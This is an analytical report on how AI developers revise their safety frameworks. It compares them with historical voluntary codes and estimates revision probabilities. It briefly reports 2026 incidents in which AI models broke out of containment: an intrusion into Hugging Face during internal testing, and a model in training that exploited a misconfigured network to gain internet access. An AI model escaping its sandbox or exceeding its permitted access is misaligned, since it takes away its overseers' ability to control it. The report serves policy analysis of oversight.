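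Someone comparing the four editions would see steady improvement but miss the departures. An AI developer cannot leave its own framework in the same way, but it can remove a commitment or move it to a less binding document.

### The recombinant DNA rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled fears that scientists would create new kinds of plague or alter human evolution. In July 1974, a group of scientists published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone did, and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

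In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and concluded, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied to its own laboratories and to those it funded (NIH, 1976).

The guidelines were compulsory for many researchers, so they were not a purely voluntary code. They still belong in this comparison because scientists proposed restrictions on their own work and private companies then chose to follow the guidelines.

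People objected to the first version of the guidelines for opposite reasons. Within weeks, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy wrote to President Ford because they wanted all researchers, including those at companies, to follow the guidelines. Many biologists thought the rules were far too strict for experiments that posed little danger.

The biologists largely got what they wanted when NIH finished its first major revision of the recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978, after two and a half years. *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, by Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time, describes a mock telegram from the Vatican celebrating the end of the struggle.

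The revision relaxed the rules for many experiments, but it also broadened the advisory committee. NIH added 14 members that month, six of whom were not biologists (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In January 1980 the agency lowered the requirements for physical containment (barriers that keep organisms from escaping) for some experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*. About 80% of all studies used that strain. NIH kept adjusting the rules every few months, and in April 1982 it accepted its committee's advice to keep them compulsory.

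Congress never extended the guidelines to private companies, so the gap that worried the two senators remained. But the predicted plagues never came, and relaxing the guidelines looks right in hindsight. Holding biologists to the 1976 rules would have slowed useful research for little or no gain in safety. A developer that wants the freedom to loosen its framework can fairly cite this case.

NIH's relaxation of its rules is a weaker precedent for some of the changes AI developers have made. NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the risk was lower than scientists had feared. Anthropic did not claim to have such evidence when it dropped its implied commitment to pause. NIH's committee also discussed proposed changes and public comments in open session before the director decided. In addition, NIH did not sell the products of the research.

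### The film Production Code

The Hollywood studios' trade association adopted the Production Code in March 1930 to govern what films could show. The Code was detailed, but the association could not enforce it. Its staff could ask a studio to cut a scene, but the studio could then appeal to a jury of producers from other studios, who had a reason to be lenient because they might later need the same favour.

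Catholic bishops organised the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid films they considered immoral. In the summer of 1934, about four years and three months after adopting the Code, the association set up an office under Joseph Breen to approve films. The association also abolished the producers' jury and announced a $25,000 fine for any member that released a film without the office's seal. The big studios owned many of the best cinemas, so few good cinemas would show a film without a seal.

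Films changed within months, although the studios had hardly altered the Code's rules on content. Historians still call the sound films of the early 1930s "pre-Code", even though the Code was in force for most of that period. A reviewer who compared only the content rules would have missed the change in enforcement, which was the most important change in the Code's history. For an AI safety framework, the equivalent might be a contract that gives an outside body the power to block a release, while the capability thresholds stay the same.

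Better enforcement does not help if the rules are bad. Hollywood's Production Code prohibited romance between black and white characters and any reference to homosexuality, and Joseph Breen's office made those bans more effective. A critic of an AI framework should check that its thresholds and safeguards make sense before asking for stronger enforcement.

The association loosened the Code in 1956 and 1966, then replaced it with age ratings in November 1968. Studios could now release almost anything, as long as audiences knew what they were getting. King and Lenox cite the ratings board as an example of a certifier that works independently of the trade association.

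Anthropic made a comparable move from prohibition to disclosure when it dropped its implied pause and promised regular Risk Reports. Disclosure works better for films, because someone who dislikes violence can read a rating and skip the film. A hospital cannot avoid a cyberattack by reading a developer's Risk Report, so disclosing risks like these mainly helps if governments, investors or customers can act on what they learn.

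### Google's AI Principles

Google's AI Principles are the closest of the five cases to an AI safety framework, because one AI company wrote them and could change them on its own. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its principles on 7 June. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue other work with the military.

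Nobody outside Google had the power to decide whether a project broke these promises. Google announced an external advisory council in March 2019 but dissolved it after about a week, when employees and others objected to some of the members. Google continued to review projects internally.

The principles influenced Google's decisions, at least at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them. By December 2022 it had won a share of the successor contract, while its pledges on weapons and surveillance were still in force. This was not clearly a breach, since cloud services are not necessarily weapons. But Google had become more willing to work with the military well before it revised the principles.

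On 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing the principles, Google removed both pledges. In the new version, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

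One can reasonably argue that democracies need capable AI for defence and that a flat ban on weapons work was too broad. That could have justified a narrower pledge, such as one against weapons that choose human targets without a person's approval. Google instead replaced two specific prohibitions with language so general that a critic would struggle to show Google had broken it.

On the same day, Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which was mostly stricter than the first. Google had therefore strengthened its framework for severe risks and weakened its pledge on how people could use its technology. Someone relying on a general impression of whether Google takes AI safety seriously would have predicted only one of these changes. A critic would do better to look at how a company has treated the specific kind of commitment in question.

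### Timing and direction

The table measures each interval from the first published version. For the recombinant DNA rules, that is the 1976 guidelines, not the Asilomar meeting.

| Code | Time to first substantial revision | Weakness in the first version | Time until repaired | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 13 years | Nobody outside checked members' claims | About 15 years | Stricter |
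| Equator Principles | 3 years 1 month | Banks did not have to account for how they applied the rules | Partly after 3 years 1 month | Stricter, but four large banks left |
| Recombinant DNA rules | 2 years 6 months | Private companies were not bound | Not repaired | Looser, as evidence accumulated |
| Film Production Code | 4 years 3 months | Studios could escape enforcement | 4 years 3 months | Stricter in 1934, looser from 1956 |
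| Google's AI Principles | 6 years 8 months | Nobody outside could enforce the pledges | Not repaired | Looser |

The median time to a first substantial revision is four years and three months, and three of the five codes had one within five years. Only the Production Code's first revision fully fixed the weakness listed here, while the banks and the chemical industry made partial fixes. AI safety frameworks have a similar record on outside verification. AI developers have revised their frameworks much faster, but there is little sign so far that this speed has improved outside verification.

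The result here also depends on which weakness is chosen. If the main complaint about the recombinant DNA rules had been that biologists dominated the committee, the 1978 revision would count as at least a partial fix after two and a half years.

### The codes nobody remembers

The five codes are a poor sample because they are famous. Responsible Care lasted long enough for economists to study it, the Production Code shaped Hollywood for decades, and Google attracted attention by abandoning its pledges. A trade association that wrote a code in 1990, never revised it and stopped mentioning it would have left little record.

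This probably makes revision look more common than it is. Suppose twenty industries write codes, five revise theirs within five years, and the other fifteen let theirs lapse. If historians remember only the five revised codes, it will look as though every code gets revised, when only 25% were. The five real cases compared here all had at least one substantial revision, so they cannot show how often a code is never revised.

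It is less clear how fame distorts the apparent direction of change. Codes that survive may be the ones companies strengthened, which would make improvement look too common. But people also remember broken promises better than promises that companies quietly kept, which would make weakening look too common. The availability of data also limits which codes can be studied. King and Lenox noted that they were studying one of the most measured industries, in a country with elaborate rules on public reporting, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

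A list of codes compiled without regard to how they turned out would give a better base rate. The closest thing to such a list is a table by Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and recorded when each began. She found that associations imposed such codes only in industries that the public regarded as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe, so her list is more relevant to AI than a list of all corporate policies would be.

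Founding dates are not enough, because someone would still have to trace every code on the list, record each substantial revision, and find out when companies stopped following the codes that disappeared. They would also need to include codes that associations dropped before Nash made her list. Until somebody does this, three revisions in five cases should count as weak evidence about the chance of a revision within five years, and probably as an overestimate for voluntary codes in general.

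## What has caused frameworks and codes to be revised

After accidents, AI developers have tightened their practices within days or weeks, mostly without changing their safety frameworks. They were more likely to change the text when a commitment was about to become burdensome, and they usually loosened it. Scheduled reviews, legal duties and pressure from competitors can also lead to revisions, and several causes often act at once. Identifying the cause of a revision gives some idea of whether the next one will strengthen or weaken the framework.

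### Scheduled reviews and planned adaptation

A review schedule makes somebody reread a framework even when nothing has gone wrong. It doesn't determine whether the reviewer tightens a threshold, relaxes it or leaves it alone. If schedules prompt revisions, new versions should appear near their due dates, and developers should sometimes report that they reviewed the text and left it unchanged.

Google DeepMind's record fits this fairly well. Its versions came 263, 230 and 207 days apart, all within the one-year limit it now sets itself. OpenAI's record fits poorly. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI promised a review at least once a year, so one was due by April 2026. It does not appear to have published a new version or a finding that the old one was adequate. In May, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it had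 decided that it needed a broader one.

OpenAI may have carried out the review and approved a text that it found inadequate four months later, which would not necessarily have been careless given how quickly its models were improving. Or it may have missed the review. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and that is a serious flaw in a promise meant to reassure them.

Reviews are only one part of planned adaptation, which means designing rules to be revised as evidence arrives. In a 2010 survey of American risk regulation, McCray, Oye and Petersen used the term for programmes that both revise their rules in light of new knowledge and take steps to produce that knowledge. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often missed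 this deadline even though it is set by statute, but the statute has allowed campaigners to sue to make it complete its reviews.

Among the AI developers, Anthropic comes closest to meeting this standard. Its Risk Reports regularly provide it with evidence, and it has edited its automated-research threshold twice since February 2026. But Anthropic produces most of the evidence itself and decides how to respond to it. Microsoft's six-monthly discussions and OpenAI's annual review follow a set schedule, but neither company has promised to publish its conclusions.

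OpenAI has asked governments for a firmer commitment than it makes in its own framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve", which means planned changes would only make the rules stricter. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises only to "potentially update" the text.

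Planned adaptation also needs people assigned to revise the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI broke up the team that knew the framework best shortly before promising to rewrite it.

### Legal duties

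A law can make a developer include things in its framework that it would otherwise leave out. The threat of a law can have a similar effect if the developer hopes to avoid a stricter one. Legal duties mostly strengthen a framework's coverage and the developer's disclosures. When a legal duty causes a revision, the new text will probably use the law's definitions and categories, including ones the developer had previously rejected.

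OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it published in May 2026, has these features. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

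Besides harmful manipulation, the document covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had also left out of its tracked categories in 2025. Its coverage of manipulation is thin, though. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to rely on monitoring after release.

To meet its duties on revision, OpenAI makes these commitments:

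| Subject | What OpenAI undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the document | Assess it at least once every 12 months, counting from the dates when the California law and the EU Code took effect |
| Publishing changes | Publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of a material update |
| Failures to follow the EU Code | Write and carry out a plan to put them right |
| Reports on its most capable models | Decide every six months whether to update them |

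New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add another set of duties. OpenAI does not name it in the document.

These commitments are more specific than the ones in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI lists what it should consider in an assessment, including new capabilities, new safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Material changes go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of its Irish subsidiary. But OpenAI only commits to publishing material changes and the reasons for them. If an annual assessment leads to no change, outsiders may never learn what OpenAI considered.

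### Why developers keep two documents

OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which may go further than the law, define catastrophic risk differently and not use the computing-power thresholds that determine which models the law covers. Anthropic similarly uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet Californian, New York and European requirements, according to Blockchain News, a trade site that is not a strong source.

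Legal risk probably gives developers another reason to keep their most demanding commitments out of the compliance document. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise in that document carries legal risk, while the same promise in a voluntary document may carry much less. Keeping the two separate also has some benefit for the public, because company lawyers would remove most ambitious promises if all of them were enforceable.

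But the separation means that OpenAI can still change the most important parts of the voluntary framework. The top cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's compliance document has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. In the compliance document, it allows development to continue if OpenAI itself judges that the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels". OpenAI could apparently delete the halt rule from the Preparedness Framework without changing the compliance document it wrote for regulators.

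The Midas Project's complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex rested on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since named the newer document as the framework that the law requires, so a similar complaint would probably have to start with that document. A critic could still argue that the two documents should be read together, because OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices.

The compliance document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use "in some cases", for risks that involve a model getting around oversight. The July intrusion into Hugging Face happened during internal testing of an unreleased model, so it is unclear how much of the document would have applied.

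### Competitors and customers

Competition can strengthen or weaken a framework. It weakens commitments when a developer fears that keeping them will make it fall behind its rivals, and all three leading developers have added or widened provisions that make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. When a developer says it revised its framework because of competition, that is good evidence, since a company seldom gains by admitting that it is watching its competitors.

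Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes an opposite effect that he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same influence. This is plausible, but he is describing the success of his own strategy. Confirming it would require a case where a rival adopted the practice soon afterwards and nothing else explained the change better.

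Embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, are a possible case. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI announced the first phase of its own programme in November. The cause is hard to isolate because the July intrusions had already created demand for outside checks, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with large AI companies, had recommended similar steps.

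Companies seem more willing to copy each other's testing and disclosure than each other's restraint. A developer can publish another report without falling far behind, but pausing gives its rivals time to catch up. This may be why revisions have fixed so few of the weaknesses in what frameworks require when safeguards are missing.

OpenAI has made the same point about its own pause. On 30 November its leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are sufficient. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of stopping work on its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards. So far it has responded by asking others to accept the same limits and has not rewritten its own.

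### Commitments that are about to become costly

A promise to pause at a distant threshold requires little of a developer at first. As its models approach the threshold, the developer has to buy better security, delay a product or change the promise. This pressure mostly weakens frameworks. It probably caused a revision if the developer loosened a commitment shortly before it would have applied, without evidence that the risk had fallen.

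Two of Anthropic's revisions fit this description. In May 2025 it weakened a security footnote eight days before its first ASL-3 model, and in February 2026 it removed its implied commitment to pause. In the February text, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while less careful competitors carried on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the commitment in response to a problem it expected.

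The timing does not prove that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Developers learn most about a threshold as they approach it, so honest corrections tend to come at the same time as convenient ones. Readers can distinguish them by asking whether the developer learned that the risk was lower, as the National Institutes of Health did with recombinant DNA, or only that its old policy might not work, as Anthropic did before February 2026.

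OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a counterexample, at least so far. In August 2026, its rules for Critical models became burdensome for the first time. OpenAI paused the affected work, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without first loosening the framework. The promised rewrite will be a better test, because OpenAI will decide whether to keep the halt rule after learning how burdensome it is.

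### The accidents of 2026

Accidents expose weaknesses that people had missed or ignored, and make it embarrassing not to fix them. They nearly always push towards stricter rules, while a long period without accidents makes rules easier to relax. If an accident caused a revision, we would expect the new rule to address the failure that the accident exposed and to follow within months. For example, the payment-card council changed its standard six months after researchers published the POODLE attack.

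The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a serious accident, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that Anthropic soon disclosed breaches by its own models. If accidents reliably improve frameworks, the second half of 2026 should have produced some of the clearest examples.

OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In an addition to its original notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had also brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved.

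It is harder to tell how much the accident caused what followed, because OpenAI was also worried at the time about Astra, which had no part in the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. By November, OpenAI was describing its stronger safeguards as changes made since the incident, which it said had shown the danger of relying on isolation alone.

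The monitoring rules help to separate the two causes. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployments, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results) for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That rule covers models much less capable than Astra and closes the gap that the July intrusion exposed, so the intrusion was probably its main cause. On 7 August OpenAI extended the monitoring to all other uses of Astra with tools, because it had decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, which was already in the framework.

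A second escape followed on 20 September. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and gained limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

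The table sorts the main responses of both companies by the form they took. Some of them had causes other than the accidents.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Form |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops frontier models executing code or reaching the internet in research clusters | Temporary stop |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security requirements | Use of an existing threshold |
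| 18 August | OpenAI describes wider monitoring and stronger isolation | Continuing practice, set out in a post |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Temporary pause |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it will "evolve" the Preparedness Framework | Promise without a date |
| September | OpenAI adopts a process for disclosing unexpected model behaviour | Separate framework |
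| September | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | Temporary stop |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases | Early guidelines, with a framework promised |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes training without live internet access and safety reviews at each stage | Continuing practice, set out in a post |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before using new frontier models in AI research | Continuing practice, set out in an essay |
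| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model and pauses general releases of new frontier models | Temporary delay and pause |

As far as is publicly known, none of these new measures had been added to the Preparedness Framework or the RSP by 4 December. OpenAI's framework was still at version 2, then 598 days old, and the company had promised 108 days earlier to change it.

OpenAI gave few details about that change. It said the new text would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. It gave no deadline and did not say whether it would keep the halt rule or the escape clause. News reports called this a rewrite, which may prove accurate, but "evolve" could also describe a much smaller change.

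The safety-case guidelines may indicate how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework will change next. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is working on a framework to codify the practice. If that becomes a requirement in the Preparedness Framework, it would strengthen the framework, because version 2 concentrates on testing before release.

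OpenAI has finished other documents in the meantime. *أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, reported that the new disclosure process covers worrying behaviour even when OpenAI has not yet explained or fixed it, and that the company released six cases with the announcement. In October OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. It acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Both documents may be useful, but neither determines what OpenAI must do when a model crosses a capability threshold.

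Anthropic's steps of 30 November are weaker evidence that accidents cause revisions. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay to the next model, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. The 14-day delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself. It came 20 days after Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold, so progress in AI research may explain the delay better than the July breaches do.

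Anthropic still accepted setbacks to its launches within two weeks of joining the stock market. It described them as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

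It would be too early to conclude that accidents don't change frameworks. Less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face intrusion, and the shortest gap before any major revision by a leading developer was 230 days. OpenAI may also be right to test new safeguards before writing them into a policy, since a rule drafted in the first week could have required the wrong kind of isolation.

But once public attention moves on, OpenAI will have a reason to cut back on monitoring, which uses computing power, and it did not promise in its August post to tell anyone if it does. Putting the rule in the Preparedness Framework would make a later cut easier to spot, and putting it in the compliance document would require OpenAI to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

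## Estimating the chance of a revision within five years

A leading AI developer will very probably make a major revision to its safety framework within five years. The chance is about 92% judging by the record of the three leading developers, or about 80% on a more cautious estimate that also draws on technical standards. The chance that a revision will fix a particular weakness in that time is much lower, and probably below 50% for the weaknesses that developers have been slowest to fix.

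### From a revision rate to a probability

By 4 December 2026, Anthropic's framework had existed for 3.21 years, OpenAI's for 2.96 and Google DeepMind's for 2.55. The three companies made five major revisions over this total of 8.72 framework-years, and none appears to have made another since the November count. Dividing 5 by 8.72 gives a rate of 0.573 major revisions per framework per year.

The simplest way to turn this rate into a probability is to assume that a revision is equally likely on any day. The chance on a given day is then 0.573 ÷ 365, or about 0.16%, so the chance of no revision that day is about 99.84%. The chance of no revision for five years, or 1,826 days in a row, is 99.84% multiplied by itself that many times, which is about 6%. The chance of at least one revision is therefore about 94%.

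Statisticians call this a Poisson process and use a shortcut for the multiplication:

Chance of at least one revision = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Here exp(−x) is 2.718 raised to the power −x. With a rate of 0.573 and five years, the formula gives 1 − exp(−2.87), which is again 94%.

The formula treats 0.573 as if it were the true rate, but five revisions cannot establish it that precisely. A gamma model deals with this by spreading the probability over many possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. It needs a starting assumption, called a prior, about which rates were plausible before anyone looked at the data. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice when little is known, and here it amounts to adding half a revision to the count. The formula becomes:

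Chance of at least one revision = 1 − (8.72 ÷ 13.72)^5.5

The 13.72 is the 8.72 years observed plus the five years ahead, and the 5.5 is the five revisions plus the extra half. The estimated chance of a revision within five years is about 92%.

This is lower than 94% because the true rate is uncertain, and a lower rate would reduce the chance more than a higher rate would increase it. If the true rate were half of 0.573 a year, the chance would fall to 76%, while double the rate would raise it only to just under 100%. Under the same model, there is a 95% probability that the rate is between 0.22 and 1.26 a year, which corresponds to five-year chances from 67% to more than 99%.

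Laplace's rule gives a lower figure, 80%. All three leading developers have made at least one major revision, and the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives four out of five. The rule does not account for the second revisions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind made, or for the fact that the companies made their first revisions in less than 17 months while the forecast covers 60. The better estimate for the leading three is therefore 92%, although the lower figure reflects how few companies are involved.

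The result also depends on which versions count as major.

| Major revisions counted | Rate a year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3: leaving out Anthropic's version 2.0 and Google DeepMind's 3.0 | 0.34 | 82% |
| 4: leaving out only Google DeepMind's 3.0 | 0.46 | 90% |
| 5: the main count | 0.57 | 94% |
| 6: adding Google DeepMind's 3.1 | 0.69 | 97% |
| 10: the main count plus Anthropic's five minor revisions with substance | 1.15 | Over 99% |

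The case for counting Google DeepMind's version 3.1 as a revision is now slightly stronger, because Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses the model against the tracked levels that version 3.1 introduced. Still, counting six revisions instead of five raises the estimate by only three percentage points. Whether to count a single version affects the five-year estimate less than it affected the typical gap between revisions.

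### All twelve developers

The leading three may revise their frameworks unusually often. By 4 December, the other nine developers on METR's list had each had a framework in place for at least 1.68 years, which adds at least 15.1 framework-years to the total. If none of the nine made a major revision, the rate for all twelve is 5 ÷ 23.8, or 0.21 a year, and the five-year chance is 65%.

That assumption is probably too pessimistic. xAI replaced its draft in 2025, and at least one other company outside the leading three has expanded its document. Counting two more major revisions raises the chance to 77%.

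Laplace's rule would be misleading here. Three of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks, so the rule gives (3 + 1)/(12 + 2), or 29%. But it would count the other nine as having gone five years without a revision, when several of them have had less than two years to make one.

A pooled rate may not describe any actual developer. Suppose the leading three each continue to make 0.573 revisions a year and the other nine never revise. A developer picked at random would then have a 24% chance of making a revision within five years (3/12 × 94%), even though the pooled rate gives 65%. The pooled rate is therefore most useful for a developer with no record of its own. Once a company has kept the same text for three or four years, its own inactivity should count for more.

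### Regular and random timing

The chance of a revision depends on how revisions are spaced as well as on their average rate. If a technical standard had a new edition exactly every seven years, a randomly chosen five-year period would have a 71% chance (5 ÷ 7) of containing one. The period would contain no new edition only if it started within two years after the last one.

If the editions come at random but still average one every seven years, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − exp(−5/7), or 51%. Random timing sometimes puts two editions close together and leaves long gaps between others, so more five-year periods have no new edition than if the editions were evenly spaced.

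If editions appear at regular intervals, the date of the last one also helps with the estimate. With a seven-year interval, someone who asks a month after a new edition will wait nearly seven years for the next, while someone who asks three years later will see one within five. The date doesn't help if the timing is random.

Whether the leading AI developers revise their frameworks at regular intervals or at random hardly affects the chance of a revision within five years. At 0.573 revisions a year, the average gap is 637 days, so a developer revising at regular intervals would be certain to make at least one revision in five years, while one revising at random would have a 94% chance. Over a single year, the chances are 57% and 44%.

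The AI record looks somewhat more regular than random. None of the eight gaps between major versions, including three that are unfinished, is shorter than 230 days. If revisions arrived at random at the estimated rate, the chance of all eight gaps being that long would be about 6%. This is weak evidence, partly because the counting rule leaves out revisions with small changes. Anthropic published version 3.1 five weeks after version 3.0, which would have been a very short gap if the changes had been large enough to count.

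OpenAI's August 2026 promise to change its Preparedness Framework is better evidence than either kind of timing. It makes a major revision within five years more likely for OpenAI than the general rate implies. But the promise has no deadline, so it is much weaker evidence about the chance of a major revision within one year.

### Whether a revision repairs a named weakness

The repair rate for a weakness is the revision rate multiplied by the share of revisions that fix it. If one revision in five fixes it, the repair rate is 0.573 × 0.2, or 0.115 a year. The formula for revisions then gives an 11% chance of a repair within one year and 44% within five.

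The fix shares of 0.2 and 0.5 in the table are illustrative. The share of 0.14 is the starting figure for outside verification, which none of the five major revisions fixed.

| Fix share | Repair within one year | Repair within five years | Average time the weakness stands during the five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 8% | 34% | 4.1 years |
| 0.2 | 11% | 44% | 3.8 years |
| 0.5 | 25% | 76% | 2.7 years |

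The last column measures exposure. Even with a fix share of 0.5, which is generous for most of the weaknesses that critics have named, the weakness would remain for more than half of the five years on average. Someone who hears "76% within five years" could easily expect a shorter wait, because a repair in the last month counts the same toward that figure as one in the first.

These estimates assume that each revision is an independent chance to repair the weakness. That would be reasonable if developers left weaknesses in place mainly through oversight or lack of time. But a fix share of 0.2 could mean that one developer in five is willing to make the repair and the other four never will. In that case, further revisions by an unwilling developer don't help, and the chance of a repair within five years is 0.2 × 94%, or 19%.

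The true figure is probably between 19% and 44%, depending on the weakness. An ambiguous threshold is closer to the first situation, since Anthropic has edited its own wording several times. The power to proceed without planned safeguards is closer to the second, because developers' commercial reason to keep that power will still apply at the next revision.

### When a repair is undone

Developers can also undo improvements to their frameworks. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and 330 days later it removed it. Someone who checked the framework in 2025 would have recorded an improvement that was gone by the end of February 2026.

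A model with two states can include such reversals. The weakness starts unrepaired, developers repair it at one rate, and they undo the repair at another:

Chance that the repair is in place = repair rate ÷ (repair rate + reversal rate) × [1 − exp(−(repair rate + reversal rate) × years)]

Suppose the repair rate is 0.115 a year and the reversal rate is 0.057, an illustrative figure that amounts to one major revision in ten undoing the repair. The first part of the formula is 0.115 ÷ 0.172, or 67%, which is the share of the time the repair would be in place in the long run. The second part, 58%, is how far the chance of the repair being in place has moved from zero towards that long-run share after five years. Multiplying the two gives a 39% chance that the repair is in place at that point.

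So the developer has a 44% chance of making the repair within five years, but a 39% chance of having it in place at the end. The difference is small because most repairs in this example come late and, at a reversal rate of 0.057, last more than 17 years on average. The entry-level researcher threshold lasted less than a year. If repairs lasted three and a half years on average, the chance of having one in place at year five would be about 25%.

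One removed threshold is not enough to estimate how often developers reverse repairs to their frameworks. Anthropic may also have had better reasons for removing it than a developer would have for undoing a more important repair. Still, the removal suggests that people should hesitate to assume a repair is permanent, especially if the developer has not yet had to give anything up to keep it.

### Small numbers and copying

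The gamma model accounts for the small number of revisions but wrongly assumes that they are independent. The three companies borrow ideas from one another and respond to the same events. GovAI expected version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy to affect what other companies did next, and hoped they would adopt their own Risk Reports and Roadmaps.

A rough way to allow for copying is to treat the record as half as informative, as if there had been 2.5 revisions in 4.36 years. The rate stays the same, and the estimate falls only from 92% to 90%. The lower end of the 95% range falls further, from 67% to 51%.

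Copying between companies affects repairs more than it affects how often developers revise. If one company publishes a good rule for outside verification and the others adopt it, there could be several repairs in one year after none in the previous three. If a company instead finds a convenient way to loosen a commitment, the others may adopt that too, as they did with escape clauses. The share of revisions that are repairs could therefore rise or fall a lot without much change in how often developers revise.

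### New laws and company mergers

Laws could make developers revise their frameworks more often, but developers may make those revisions in separate compliance documents. For example, a new law could lead Anthropic to revise its compliance framework several times without revising the RSP.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that the compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a revision to the compliance framework might not address a critic's main complaint about internal models. Anyone using the revision rate should first decide whether the question is about the RSP or the compliance framework.

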